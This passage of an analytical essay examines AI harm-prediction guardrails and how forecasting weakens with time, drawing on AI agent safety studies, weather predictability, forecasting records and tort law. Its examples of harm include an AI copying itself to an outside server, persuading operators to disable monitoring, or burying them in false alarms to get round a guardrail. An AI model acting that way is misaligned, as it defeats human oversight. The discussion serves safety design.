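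In an example from the paper, a coin is fair, but the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. After 400 tosses, a lead of 20 for one side is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of one of the false theories. With more tosses, the predictor will at some point be just as confident in the other theory, and it will keep switching between them forever.

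A co-author who introduced the paper on an online forum anticipated the objection that obtaining such a predictor is the hard part, and agreed with it. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety. The paper also proposes looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision, so that no single theory would have to describe the whole world correctly.

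The critique is right about the theorem, but the guardrail can still work when the theorem doesn't apply. Its estimate is high enough whenever at least one theory on the shortlist gives a probability of harm no lower than the true one, even if that theory is wrong about nearly everything else. Developers can use past cases to check whether this holds for harms that appear within a year, but not for harms in 2300.

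### Counting only the added harm

The log-odds rule in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper, doesn't involve a search for the most cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues use the predictor's own probabilities, which average over theories, and give each answer a score of

max(0, log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld).

If the score reaches the threshold, the system withholds the answer. A guardrail can score an agent's actions in the same way.

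For rare events, a difference in log-odds mostly reflects the ratio of the two probabilities. An action that doubles a risk from one in a million to two in a million scores 0.69, while an action that raises a risk from 0.50 to 0.51 scores only 0.04, although the second action adds 10,000 times as much probability. In the earlier example, the deletion raised the chance of a failed audit from 0.03 to 0.04, which gives a score of 0.30. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 on this score blocks the deletion, but one with a threshold of 0.02 on the difference in probability does not, because that difference is only 0.01.

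Neither measure shows how many cases the action makes worse. If audits fail in 4% of cases with the deletion and 3% without, the deletion might cause failures in 1% of cases and prevent none, or cause them in 4% and prevent them in a different 3%. The excess of 0.01 is therefore the smallest share of cases the deletion could be harming. Bellot and colleagues discuss bounds of this kind for harm. The formula printed in their paper uses the chance of a good outcome where it needs the chance of a bad one, so these figures come from the standard version.

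The score can't fall below zero, so any action that is safer than abstention passes. Suppose the full disk has a 0.3 chance of causing a serious data loss if the agent does nothing and 0.2 if it deletes the logs. The deletion scores zero and goes ahead, even if moving the logs to another disk would have cut the risk to 0.01. Abstention isn't always the cautious option for an agent, so Bengio and colleagues say that designers need a conservative default action or policy. If the default here is to move the logs, the deletion scores 3.2 and the guardrail blocks it.

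The rule deals well with the births that follow from a delay at the ticket barrier. Bengio and colleagues prove that if we relabel possible futures without changing the past or the prior, the posterior probability is the same for the relabelled question as for the original. If one such relabelling turns "a dictator arises, given that the agent deletes the files" into "a dictator arises, given that it leaves them alone", the two probabilities are equal and the score is exactly zero. The paper uses this result in its account of training that doesn't favour particular outcomes. Applied here, the result is a mathematical version of Greaves's argument from indifference, and it relies just as heavily on the prior being symmetrical.

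### How the score changes with the horizon

The date designers write into H can determine whether the guardrail blocks an action. We can see this by scoring three actions from the background-rate model, which has 0.01 frauds a year: the deletion (a one-off chance of 0.001), the habit of discarding records (an extra 0.00001 a year) and a reckless action (a one-off chance of 0.5).

| Horizon | Deletion | Habit | Reckless action |
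|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 year | 0.69 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 0.096 | 0.0010 | 4.6 |
| 100 years | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail blocks the deletion for horizons shorter than about two years and allows it for longer ones. The background risk over a tenth of a year is only about 0.001, so the deletion doubles it. Over a century it is 0.63, and the deletion hardly changes it. A designer who extends the horizon to be more careful would make this guardrail more permissive.

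Even at 1,000 years, this guardrail still blocks the reckless action, which a guardrail based on the difference in probability would allow.

This advantage disappears at very long horizons because the paper clips every probability to lie between ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the designers choose. It clips them first because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. If ε is one in a million, the background risk alone exceeds 1 − ε after 1,382 years, so the clipped probability is the same whether or not the agent acts. Every action, even one that makes a fraud today certain, then scores exactly zero.

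Without clipping, the habit's score would keep growing and reach 0.05 at a horizon of about 5,000 years. The guardrail would then block the deletion only at horizons under two years, and the habit only at horizons of about 5,000 years or more.

Clipping also affects very small risks. If an action raises the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to 900 in a billion, both probabilities are below ε and the score is again zero. A designer who cares about such risks needs a much smaller ε and a predictor that is accurate at that scale.

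### One answer and a whole deployment

A system may release thousands of answers, each scoring just below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on how much the whole deployment raises the log-odds of H compared with a system that always abstains. They say that checking each answer doesn't guarantee that the total stays within this limit, so developers have to show separately that it does for the particular event and system.

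To see how large the gap could be, suppose each answer adds 0.05 to the natural log-odds of H and these increases add up. About 138 answers would then raise the probability of H from 0.001 to one half.

If the number of answers is fixed, the designers can divide the total limit among them. With a limit of 0.05 for 1,000 answers, each may add up to 0.00005. They could also keep a running total of the increases, so that a risky answer leaves less room for later ones. Either method needs a proven relation between the separate increases and the total, and the paper leaves the details to future work.

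The "bounded deployment horizon" that makes such a budget possible limits how long the system keeps answering, but not how far ahead H may lie. A chatbot that runs for a single day can give advice whose effects last for decades.

The paper's main theorem addresses another danger, that training might produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that systematically underestimates harm. The paper groups possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R.

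Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 healthy users only if the guardrail errs on 100 critical turns of conversation with each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that they assume independence only for illustration. But the argument doesn't cover every harm a guardrail has to assess, because one wrong estimate about one set of log files is enough to hide a fraud.

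The theorem also doesn't help with effects that nobody can foresee, because whether a predictor counts as dangerous depends on the posterior, not on what actually happens. If an action will do harm in 2300 but nothing in the posterior indicates this, a predictor that allows the action still counts as safe.

### Early events that stand for later harm

Several of the paper's examples of H are events people could observe soon after they happen. One is the loss of human oversight, perhaps because the system has copied itself to an outside server or persuaded its operators to turn off monitoring. Another is the system concentrating money, computing power or political influence in one actor's hands beyond a set level. Bengio and colleagues present these as harms in their own right, but they can also serve as proxies for later harm that is much harder to estimate.

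Suppose that an action affects some later catastrophe only by changing the probability that people lose control of the system. Let c₁ be the probability of the catastrophe if they lose control and c₀ the probability if they don't. The action's excess harm is then

(increase in the probability of losing control) × (c₁ − c₀).

c₁ might be 0.6 under one theory and 0.05 under another. If c₀ is 0.01 under both, then under either theory an action that adds 0.02 to the probability of losing control is 20 times as bad as one that adds 0.001. A guardrail that limits the loss of control can therefore rank these actions without an estimate of the distant catastrophe's probability. Its designers still need some idea of c₁ to decide how strict the threshold should be.

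An early event also gives the predictor data to learn from, such as incidents in which an AI system evades monitoring. A short horizon reduces background risk, which avoids much of the problem shown in the table. But designers still have to word the event carefully. If H is "the deployed system has taken actions that reduce human oversight", a system that always abstains has zero probability of causing H, which clipping raises to ε. With ε at one in a million and a limit of 0.05 for the whole deployment, the system may cause H with a probability of at most about 1.05 in a million. The rule was meant to measure added harm, but here it sets an absolute limit that depends almost entirely on ε, a number chosen to avoid infinities.

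An agent may also find a way to cause the later harm without the early event. For example, instead of persuading the operators to turn off monitoring, it could send them so many false alarms that they stop reading them. Bengio and colleagues concede that specifying H well enough to withstand such workarounds would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and training never rewards the predictor for avoiding H. That protects the predictor, but the agent that proposes the actions may have been trained very differently.

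For the log files, the early event could be the loss of the only copy of a record. This works well for next year's audit, because on any reasonable theory losing the record makes a fraud harder to trace. It works less well for the habit of discarding records, because theories differ on whether such losses do more to hide fraud or to prevent theft. So the difference c₁ − c₀ is positive on some theories and negative on others, and a limit on lost records might increase the later harm.

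## Experiments and forecasting records: how prediction weakens with time

A limit on lost records works only if the predictor can tell which actions will lose them. People can test how well predictors foresee harm and how quickly their accuracy falls as the harm lies further in the future. The shortest tests follow AI agents over a handful of actions. Weather forecasts cover days and weeks, and a few studies of political forecasting cover up to 25 years.

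### AI agents over the next few actions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven language models as predictors of risk in two simulated environments. In one, agents do office work with digital tools, under rules about which records they may open or publish. In the other, they do household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. Each model is given the history of a run and the agent's proposed action, and predicts whether the action at a given horizon will break a safety rule. Horizon 1 is the proposed action itself. The longest horizon is 6 in the office tasks, five actions after the proposed one, and 3 in the household tasks.

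Each answer at these horizons concerns a single action, whereas a harm query covers everything that happens up to its horizon. If an agent publishes private data in its third action and only confirms the job's status in its fourth, the correct answer for horizon 4 is "no risk", although the harm has already happened.

Zhao and colleagues plot two main measures against the horizon: accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, and risk recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags. Several models' accuracy stayed fairly steady while their recall dropped sharply after horizon 1. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly, and some of the household curves recovered at longer horizons. For Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, though, recall was lower at every later horizon than at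 horizon 1, whichever rules and prediction method it used.

Accuracy can stay high while recall collapses because most actions are harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky:

| Predictor | Risky actions flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At horizon 1 | 30 | 20 | 96.0% | 60% |
| At horizon 6 | 10 | 5 | 95.5% | 20% |
| Never gives a warning | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0% |

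This predictor misses twice as many risks at horizon 6 as at horizon 1, but its accuracy barely falls, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would overlook the decline.

Part of the real decline probably comes from the unpredictability of the agent's later actions. To foresee a violation five actions away, a predictor has to guess what the agent will do in the meantime, and the labels come from the one continuation that was recorded. If an agent has a 30% chance of publishing private data later in the run, "no risk" is the better yes-or-no answer, but it counts as a missed risk in three runs out of ten. A predictor that gave probabilities, as a harm query requires, could correctly answer 0.3.

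### Whether the forecasts make agents safer

Zhao and colleagues also gave four of the models a predictor to work with. In one setting, the agent could consult it whenever it wanted. This did little good. In the office tasks, agents asked for a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe behaviour was between 0% and 20%. In another setting, the predictor's verdict controlled a gate that could block the action, which is much closer to the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. The changes from no prediction to the enforced gate were:

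| Agent | Office: safety score | Office: task completion score | Household: tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer in the office tasks, though two of them got noticeably less done. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved. With the gate, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) per office task as they did without predictions, and about 3.2 times as many per household task.

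In one household run, the gate failed even after the predictor had flagged a danger. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold for blocking. The gate let the agent pour with the strip still live, and the run failed its safety check.

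Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by replacing the predictor's explanations with irrelevant text. The Qwen agent's safety score in the office tasks rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on agents using the predictions faithfully. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they kept the predictor's real verdict on each action, so the gate could still block the right actions.

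Reversing the verdicts as well made the gate favour the actions that the predictor rated risky and block those it rated safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, but the completion score fell to 13.7. Counting only violations makes the same mistake as treating abstention as harmless, because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, and so a broken guardrail scores very well on safety.

### Two guardrails with better results

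*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail against harm that appears late. In one example, an agent cleans up logs, which leaves later audits with nothing to trace. A language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, a set of safety rules and the agent's last few steps. It predicts what will change on the screen and separately describes longer-term effects, such as whether the action blocks a later step or cannot be undone. If the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and revises its plan.

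SafePred makes its long-term prediction directly instead of simulating the future step by step. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that language models used to simulate the future mostly learn to predict the next state, so a chain of predictions drifts away from reality. The second is that an attacker or a change in the environment may create a new risk at any stage, which a simulation of a few steps can't reliably cover. The tests by Zhao and colleagues give this choice only partial support, since neither method was consistently better. With Qwen3.5-27B in the office tasks, when the predictor had the full rules, the step-by-step method was more accurate at horizon 6 but caught fewer of the risks.

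SafePred's own results look much stronger. On tasks with short-term risks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the agent followed the safety rules 82.1% of the time without a guardrail and 98.2% with SafePred. On WASP, a set of tasks in which attackers plant instructions on web pages, the rate rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. On tasks with long-term risks, it rose from 93.2% to 100%.

The long-term figure is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues list 44 such tasks, so the improvement amounts to three tasks. A simple safety instruction in the agent's prompt also achieved 100%, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks. They report a completion rate of 35.0% on these tasks with SafePred, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives that percentage, and the rate for all tasks together is also 35.0%. It is therefore unclear how many of the long-term tasks the agent finished with SafePred.

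*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller predictor. It is a recurrent network that updates a fixed-size summary after every step, so a language model doesn't have to keep rereading the whole history. From this summary, the network calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs to keep false alarms rare. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

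On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead. It raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages match 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the test was probably small. Lin and colleagues had also trained DreamGuard on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, which contains more immediate hazards and wasn't used in training, it intervened early in only 34.8% of unsafe runs, with an average lead of 0.61 steps.

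Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, and their results differ greatly from those in SafePred's own paper. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and raised false alarms in 44.4% of the safe ones. On ASSE-Security, it flagged 14.7% of the unsafe runs.

Much of this conflict comes from what each team measured. SafePred's paper reports the share of all tasks in which the agent behaved well, and in the long-term tasks it behaved well 93.2% of the time with no guardrail at all. Lin and colleagues report the share of unsafe runs that a guardrail catches, so runs in which the agent behaves safely anyway don't raise the score. They also used recorded runs, in which an agent can't respond to advice, whereas SafePred is designed to give advice and let the agent try again. The safety rules may also contribute to the conflict, because Chen and colleagues took theirs from the papers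 that introduced each benchmark.

SafePred and the study by Zhao and colleagues also found different effects of prediction on whether agents finish their work. With SafePred, completion on OS-Harm rose from 22% to 35%, while Zhao and colleagues mostly found either no gain or a loss. The most likely explanation is that SafePred's tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that failed most of the tasks by itself and had a lot to gain from planning help. The agents in the later study already scored above 80 for completion on the office tasks.

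In all three studies, "long-term" means later in the same task. DreamGuard's average lead of 3.63 steps might be a minute of an agent's work. SafePred's long-term tasks include ones where an agent could store a password in plain text or write insecure code. A language model judges whether the agent did so, but the evaluation doesn't check whether a thief ever uses the password. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms. These results therefore give some evidence about whether a predictor would notice that an agent is about to delete the only copy of a log, but none about how well it would predict next year's audit.

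### Weather over days and weeks

Weather forecasters have measured how prediction weakens with time more thoroughly than anyone else, because they get new results every day. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. In the report's simulated atmosphere, small errors doubled every five days, which suggested, by extrapolation, that forecasts would become useless after about two weeks.

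If errors always take five days to double, there is no fixed limit on how far ahead we can forecast, because each halving of the error in the starting measurements adds five days of useful forecasts. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller errors in the atmosphere grow faster, so each halving adds less time than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first halving adds five days and each later one adds 60% as much as the one before. The total gain is then 5 + 3 + 1.8 + …, which never exceeds 12.5 days, no matter how accurate the measurements become.

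People often use "butterfly effect" for any sensitivity to small changes, but meteorologists reserve the "real" butterfly effect for this faster growth of smaller errors. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how a tiny disturbance in physics-based simulations grows quickly where moist air rises and condenses, then spreads, and after about two weeks affects even the largest weather patterns. The differences between two histories can therefore grow instead of fading like ripples on a pond, though this leaves open Shiller's separate claim that the probabilities of general outcomes stay nearly the same.

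Later estimates of the limit are slightly longer. Vonich and Hakim cite work suggesting that starting measurements ten times as good as today's would allow useful forecasts outside the tropics up to about 15 days ahead. More detailed simulations put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts, which removes some of the random error, extends the limit to about 23 days.

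AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures up to about ten days ahead. In 2023, Selz and Craig tested whether one of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, reproduces the butterfly effect. They ran it from starting conditions that differed very slightly, and the differences did not show the rapid early growth seen in physics-based models.

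Their 2026 study extended the test to several other AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no faster growth of small disturbances and no sign of a limit to prediction. Others showed faster growth, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise in the computation.

Those tests disturbed the models' inputs, but newer models generate a range of possible forecasts by themselves. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four of these newer models in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, using 50 five-day forecasts from each for the same starting date in June 2021. The differences among the forecasts spread from smaller to larger weather patterns over time, as they should, but the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of the smallest differences. A single starting date is limited evidence, though the result fits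 the earlier ones.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The data AI models learn from leave out small, fast processes, such as individual gusts and clouds, where errors grow fastest. The models still learn how these processes affect the larger weather on average, but avoid the errors that come with the missing detail.

The first test used a simplified atmosphere that Lorenz devised, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Twelve AI models with the same architecture were trained on data that varied in completeness. Models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. Models trained on the complete data came close to reproducing it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

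Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It comes in four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version shows something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that loss may instead come from accumulated errors, because the 1-hour version has to run on its own output 24 times for each day of forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call what they found the real butterfly effect.

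The important point for a guardrail is that a model can forecast what will happen very well and still be wrong about how much a small change would alter it. The people who built these weather models wanted forecasts, so they had no reason to notice this error until somebody tested for it. The error matters more when small changes push in a known direction than in cases like the delay at the ticket barrier, where the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation however fast they spread.

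### Forecasts that fit after the fact

Vonich and Hakim have challenged the two-week limit. They asked whether any starting conditions would let GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast the weather accurately for a month. They took the best estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment, ran the forecast, compared it with what happened and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times over longer and longer periods.

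Over 732 starting times in 2020, adjusting the starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, with adjustments made over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. The adjustable starting values numbered only about 1.6% of the values that the forecast had to match, so these results weren't simply due to having enough adjustable values to fit anything.

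But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell much less, by at most 21%, reached at day four. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the measurements, a second good model should have benefited far more.

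Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), confirms the suspicion. Making small adjustments to GraphCast itself improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. So did many mixtures of the two, and the quality of the forecast didn't show which mixture was right. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, and otherwise adjusted only GraphCast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that many of the original adjustments to the starting conditions had been compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

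The original result is still evidence against a fixed two-week limit on forecasting, at least for large weather patterns. But it provides little evidence about errors that start in individual storms, because GraphCast's grid was too coarse to include them. The result also illustrates a risk in judging harm predictors by how well they explain past incidents. With enough hindsight, a predictor can closely fit a long chain of events and still have the causes wrong.

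### World events over decades

Political forecasts over decades are much rarer, because someone has to record them and then wait to see whether they were right. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and national borders, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

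The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the questions where specialists had no advantage even over shorter periods. How far ahead political forecasts remain useful therefore depends on the subject, and the size of specialists' advantage on short-range questions gives some indication of how far that is.

That is encouraging, but a guardrail's designers can't conclude much from it about harm in general. For most countries in most decades, "no new nuclear weapons" is the correct forecast, so a high score may be weak evidence that a forecaster can spot the exceptions, just as accuracy was weak evidence of recall in the agent experiments. The cases are also far from independent. Twenty-five years of history contain only a few events like the break-up of the Soviet Union, which settled many questions about borders at once.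 A forecaster who got that one event right or wrong would do well or badly on all of those questions.

AI forecasters have no comparable record. A model trained on recent text has learned what happened after 1997, so the same test isn't fair unless developers train the model only on older text. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark by Ezra Karger and colleagues, avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, at horizons from a week to ten years. But its first round of forecasts dates from July 2024, so even its three-year questions won't begin to resolve until July 2027. For now, the best measurements of how AI forecasts weaken with time are those for weather and for agents.

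### Forecasting an event and forecasting a difference

A predictor can estimate the probability of harm quite accurately both with and without an action, and still get the excess harm completely wrong.

Suppose that audits fail in 4% of cases when an agent deletes the log files and in 3% when it doesn't, and that agents delete the logs at half the companies in a test. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, where a failure counts as 1, a success counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A perfect predictor, which assigns 0.04 or 0.03 as appropriate, has an expected score of 0.03375. A predictor that ignores the deletion and always assigns 0.035 has an expected score of 0.033775. The second predictor estimates the excess harm of every deletion as zero, yet its score is less than a tenth of one per cent worse, a gap that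 no ordinary test would reveal.

Most of the studies so far test only forecasts of events, not estimates of an action's effects. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts of whether a country would acquire nuclear weapons, not of what some policy contributed to it. The horizon tests by Zhao and colleagues and the early-warning tests by Lin and colleagues use recorded runs, which show what happened after an action but not what would have happened without it. Vonich and Hakim compare forecasts with the weather that occurred. Studies that compare agents with and without a guardrail do measure an effect, but it is the guardrail's effect over a whole task, not the effect of any one action.

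Among these studies, only those of the butterfly effect make the kind of comparison needed to estimate excess harm. Selz and Craig, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues, each run a model repeatedly from slightly different starting points and measure how far the results diverge. They have to judge the results against a physics-based simulation, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one gust removed.

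Computer tasks are easier to study because people can rerun them. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their gate that carried out each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result. With the Qwen agent, this version had a safety score of 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary predictions, because an action with a harmless immediate result can still be followed by a violation three actions later. Developers could instead run the task to its end many times from the same point, half of them with the action and half without. For a difference between rates of 3% and 4% to be twice its standard error, they would need about 2,700 runs of each kind. That many runs is practical on a simulated server, but developers couldn't use one to find out how the company's audit will turn out next year.

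### Estimating late effects from early measurements

Economists who study how a school or a training programme affects people's lives have the same problem. They can make a fair comparison by randomly assigning people to the programme, but the final result may take decades to appear. A partial solution is a surrogate index, which uses early measurements to estimate the late effect. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues set out the method in *The Surrogate Index* (2019).

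Estimating a late effect from early results requires an experiment that has run long enough to produce those results, and older records of other people that include both the early measurements and the final outcome. Researchers use the older records to work out how the early measurements predict the final outcome, then apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment. The estimated late effect is the difference between the average predicted outcomes of the treated and untreated groups.

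Athey and colleagues checked the method on a job-training experiment in California that had already run for nine years. They could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the full nine years using only employment in the first year and a half. The standard errors were 35% smaller than for the estimate based on all nine years of data, because the index leaves out the random events that affect people's jobs in later years.

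A company could use the same method on its logs to estimate harm without waiting for audits. As an invented example, suppose it randomly chooses which servers let an agent delete old files, and after three months investigators can trace 95% of a sample of transactions on those servers and 98% on the others. If older records show that each percentage point of lost traceability raises the probability of a failed audit by 0.004, then letting the agent delete files raises the estimated probability by 3 × 0.004, or 0.012.

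Besides random assignment, the method assumes that the action affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, and that the relationship between those measurements and the late outcome is the same in the experiment as in the older records. The formula that used the loss of human control to stand for a later catastrophe also relied on the first assumption. Deleting logs would violate that assumption if the deletions also taught dishonest employees that nobody keeps records for long, because a three-month test of traceability wouldn't reflect the resulting frauds.

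A treatment can improve an early measurement and still make the later outcome worse. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs did suppress them, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo, because the drugs caused deaths in another way.

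Athey and colleagues tested a surrogate index against one finished experiment, which gives good reason to trust it for similar programmes and periods, but much less for a new kind of action. The older data must also cover at least as long a period as the prediction. Estimating the thirty-year effect of habitually discarding records would require data on companies that began doing so at least thirty years ago, and companies have been letting AI agents delete files for only a few years.

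## Practice: where courts, regulators and AI developers stop counting consequences

Judges and regulators can't wait thirty years for data either when they decide whether a railroad must pay for a freak injury or how long a nuclear waste site must stay safe. Over the past century they have stopped counting consequences at quite different points, and they have usually explained why. Only some of their reasons also apply to a guardrail.

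### A package of fireworks

Helen Palsgraf was standing on a Long Island Railroad platform when two men ran to catch a departing train. One was carrying a small package wrapped in newspaper. A guard on the train reached out to help him aboard, another guard pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, and they injured Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and won in two lower courts, but New York's highest court ruled against her by four to three.

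In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928), Chief Judge Cardozo held that people owe a duty of care only to those whom a reasonably watchful person would see to be at risk. Nothing about the man's parcel, which was wrapped in newspaper, suggested danger to a woman far down the platform, so she had no claim even if the guards were careless with his property. Cardozo wrote that "Life will have to be made over, and human nature transformed" before the law could expect such foresight of people.

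Cardozo's rule doesn't excuse every surprising harm. A defendant can be liable without foreseeing how an accident would happen, as long as it was foreseeable that one might. Some acts, such as shooting, are so dangerous that the person doing them is liable to almost anyone they hit. Cardozo also left open whether someone who breaches a duty to a person must pay for every consequence to that person, however strange. His test limits who can sue, but it doesn't set a time after which consequences stop counting.

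In a brief later ruling in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals refused to hear the case again. It added that Palsgraf's claim would have failed even if she had been standing nearer the explosion, because nobody knew that the package held explosives.

In his dissent, Andrews argued that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable danger, and that anyone who is actually hurt may sue. The law then needs some other limit on liability, because the chain of consequences has no natural end. When a boy throws a stone into a pond, Andrews wrote, the ripples spread, the water level rises, and the history of the pond "is altered to all eternity". Smart later used ripples on a pond to argue that the effects of an act fade. Andrews was closer to Greaves's view of identity-affecting acts.

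Courts stop tracing consequences at what they call the proximate cause, and Andrews admitted that this is arbitrary: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." Under New York's rule on fires, if sparks from a train set fire to your haystack and the fire spread to your house and then your neighbour's, only you could recover damages from the railroad. For other cases Andrews offered only hints, suggesting that a court ask whether the act was a substantial factor in the injury, how many other causes intervened, whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result, and how remote it was in time and space. He included remoteness because the greater the distance, the more surely other causes affect the result.

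The two judges also used different probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one parcel in a million contains explosives, and that an explosion has a 0.5 chance of injuring a person standing where Palsgraf was. Cardozo considered the combined risk, one in two million, which no guard would worry about. Andrews thought the guards had already been careless, so he asked what one would expect to follow once the package exploded, which makes the relevant probability 0.5. A court can use that probability because the explosion has happened, but a guardrail has to allow or block the push beforehand, so it must use the combined risk.

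Modern American law defines the limit differently. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)* describes the rule in the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. A defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The usual example is a person who hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might fire it, not because the child might drop it, so under this rule the person is not liable for the injured foot.

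Deleting the only copy of a log is careless because someone may need the record, so the modern rule covers an untraced fraud but not a stranger's delay at the ticket barrier, however badly the stranger's evening ends. As a test to apply in advance, though, the rule adds less than it seems to. To know which risks make an action wrongful, someone must already have identified and weighed the foreseeable ones, which is what the guardrail is supposed to do. The rule is more useful for choosing H, since it implies that a harm belongs in the query if its risk would be a reason not to act.

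Under both the old rule and the new one, a third party's later choice doesn't automatically end a defendant's liability. Legal Planet notes that the defendant generally remains liable if the third party's intervention was foreseeable. This agrees with the verdict on the arms trader in the debate over the Paralysis Argument.

### A railway and the oil it would carry

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. An agency that has honestly described the damage may still decide that the benefits are worth it, even if a greener option exists.

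In 2020, seven Utah counties applied to build an 88-mile railway from the Uinta Basin, a remote, oil-rich area, to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages with its appendices. It covered wetlands, wildlife, air pollution and much else, but it did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling the line would encourage in the basin or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court found both effects reasonably foreseeable and threw out the Board's approval.

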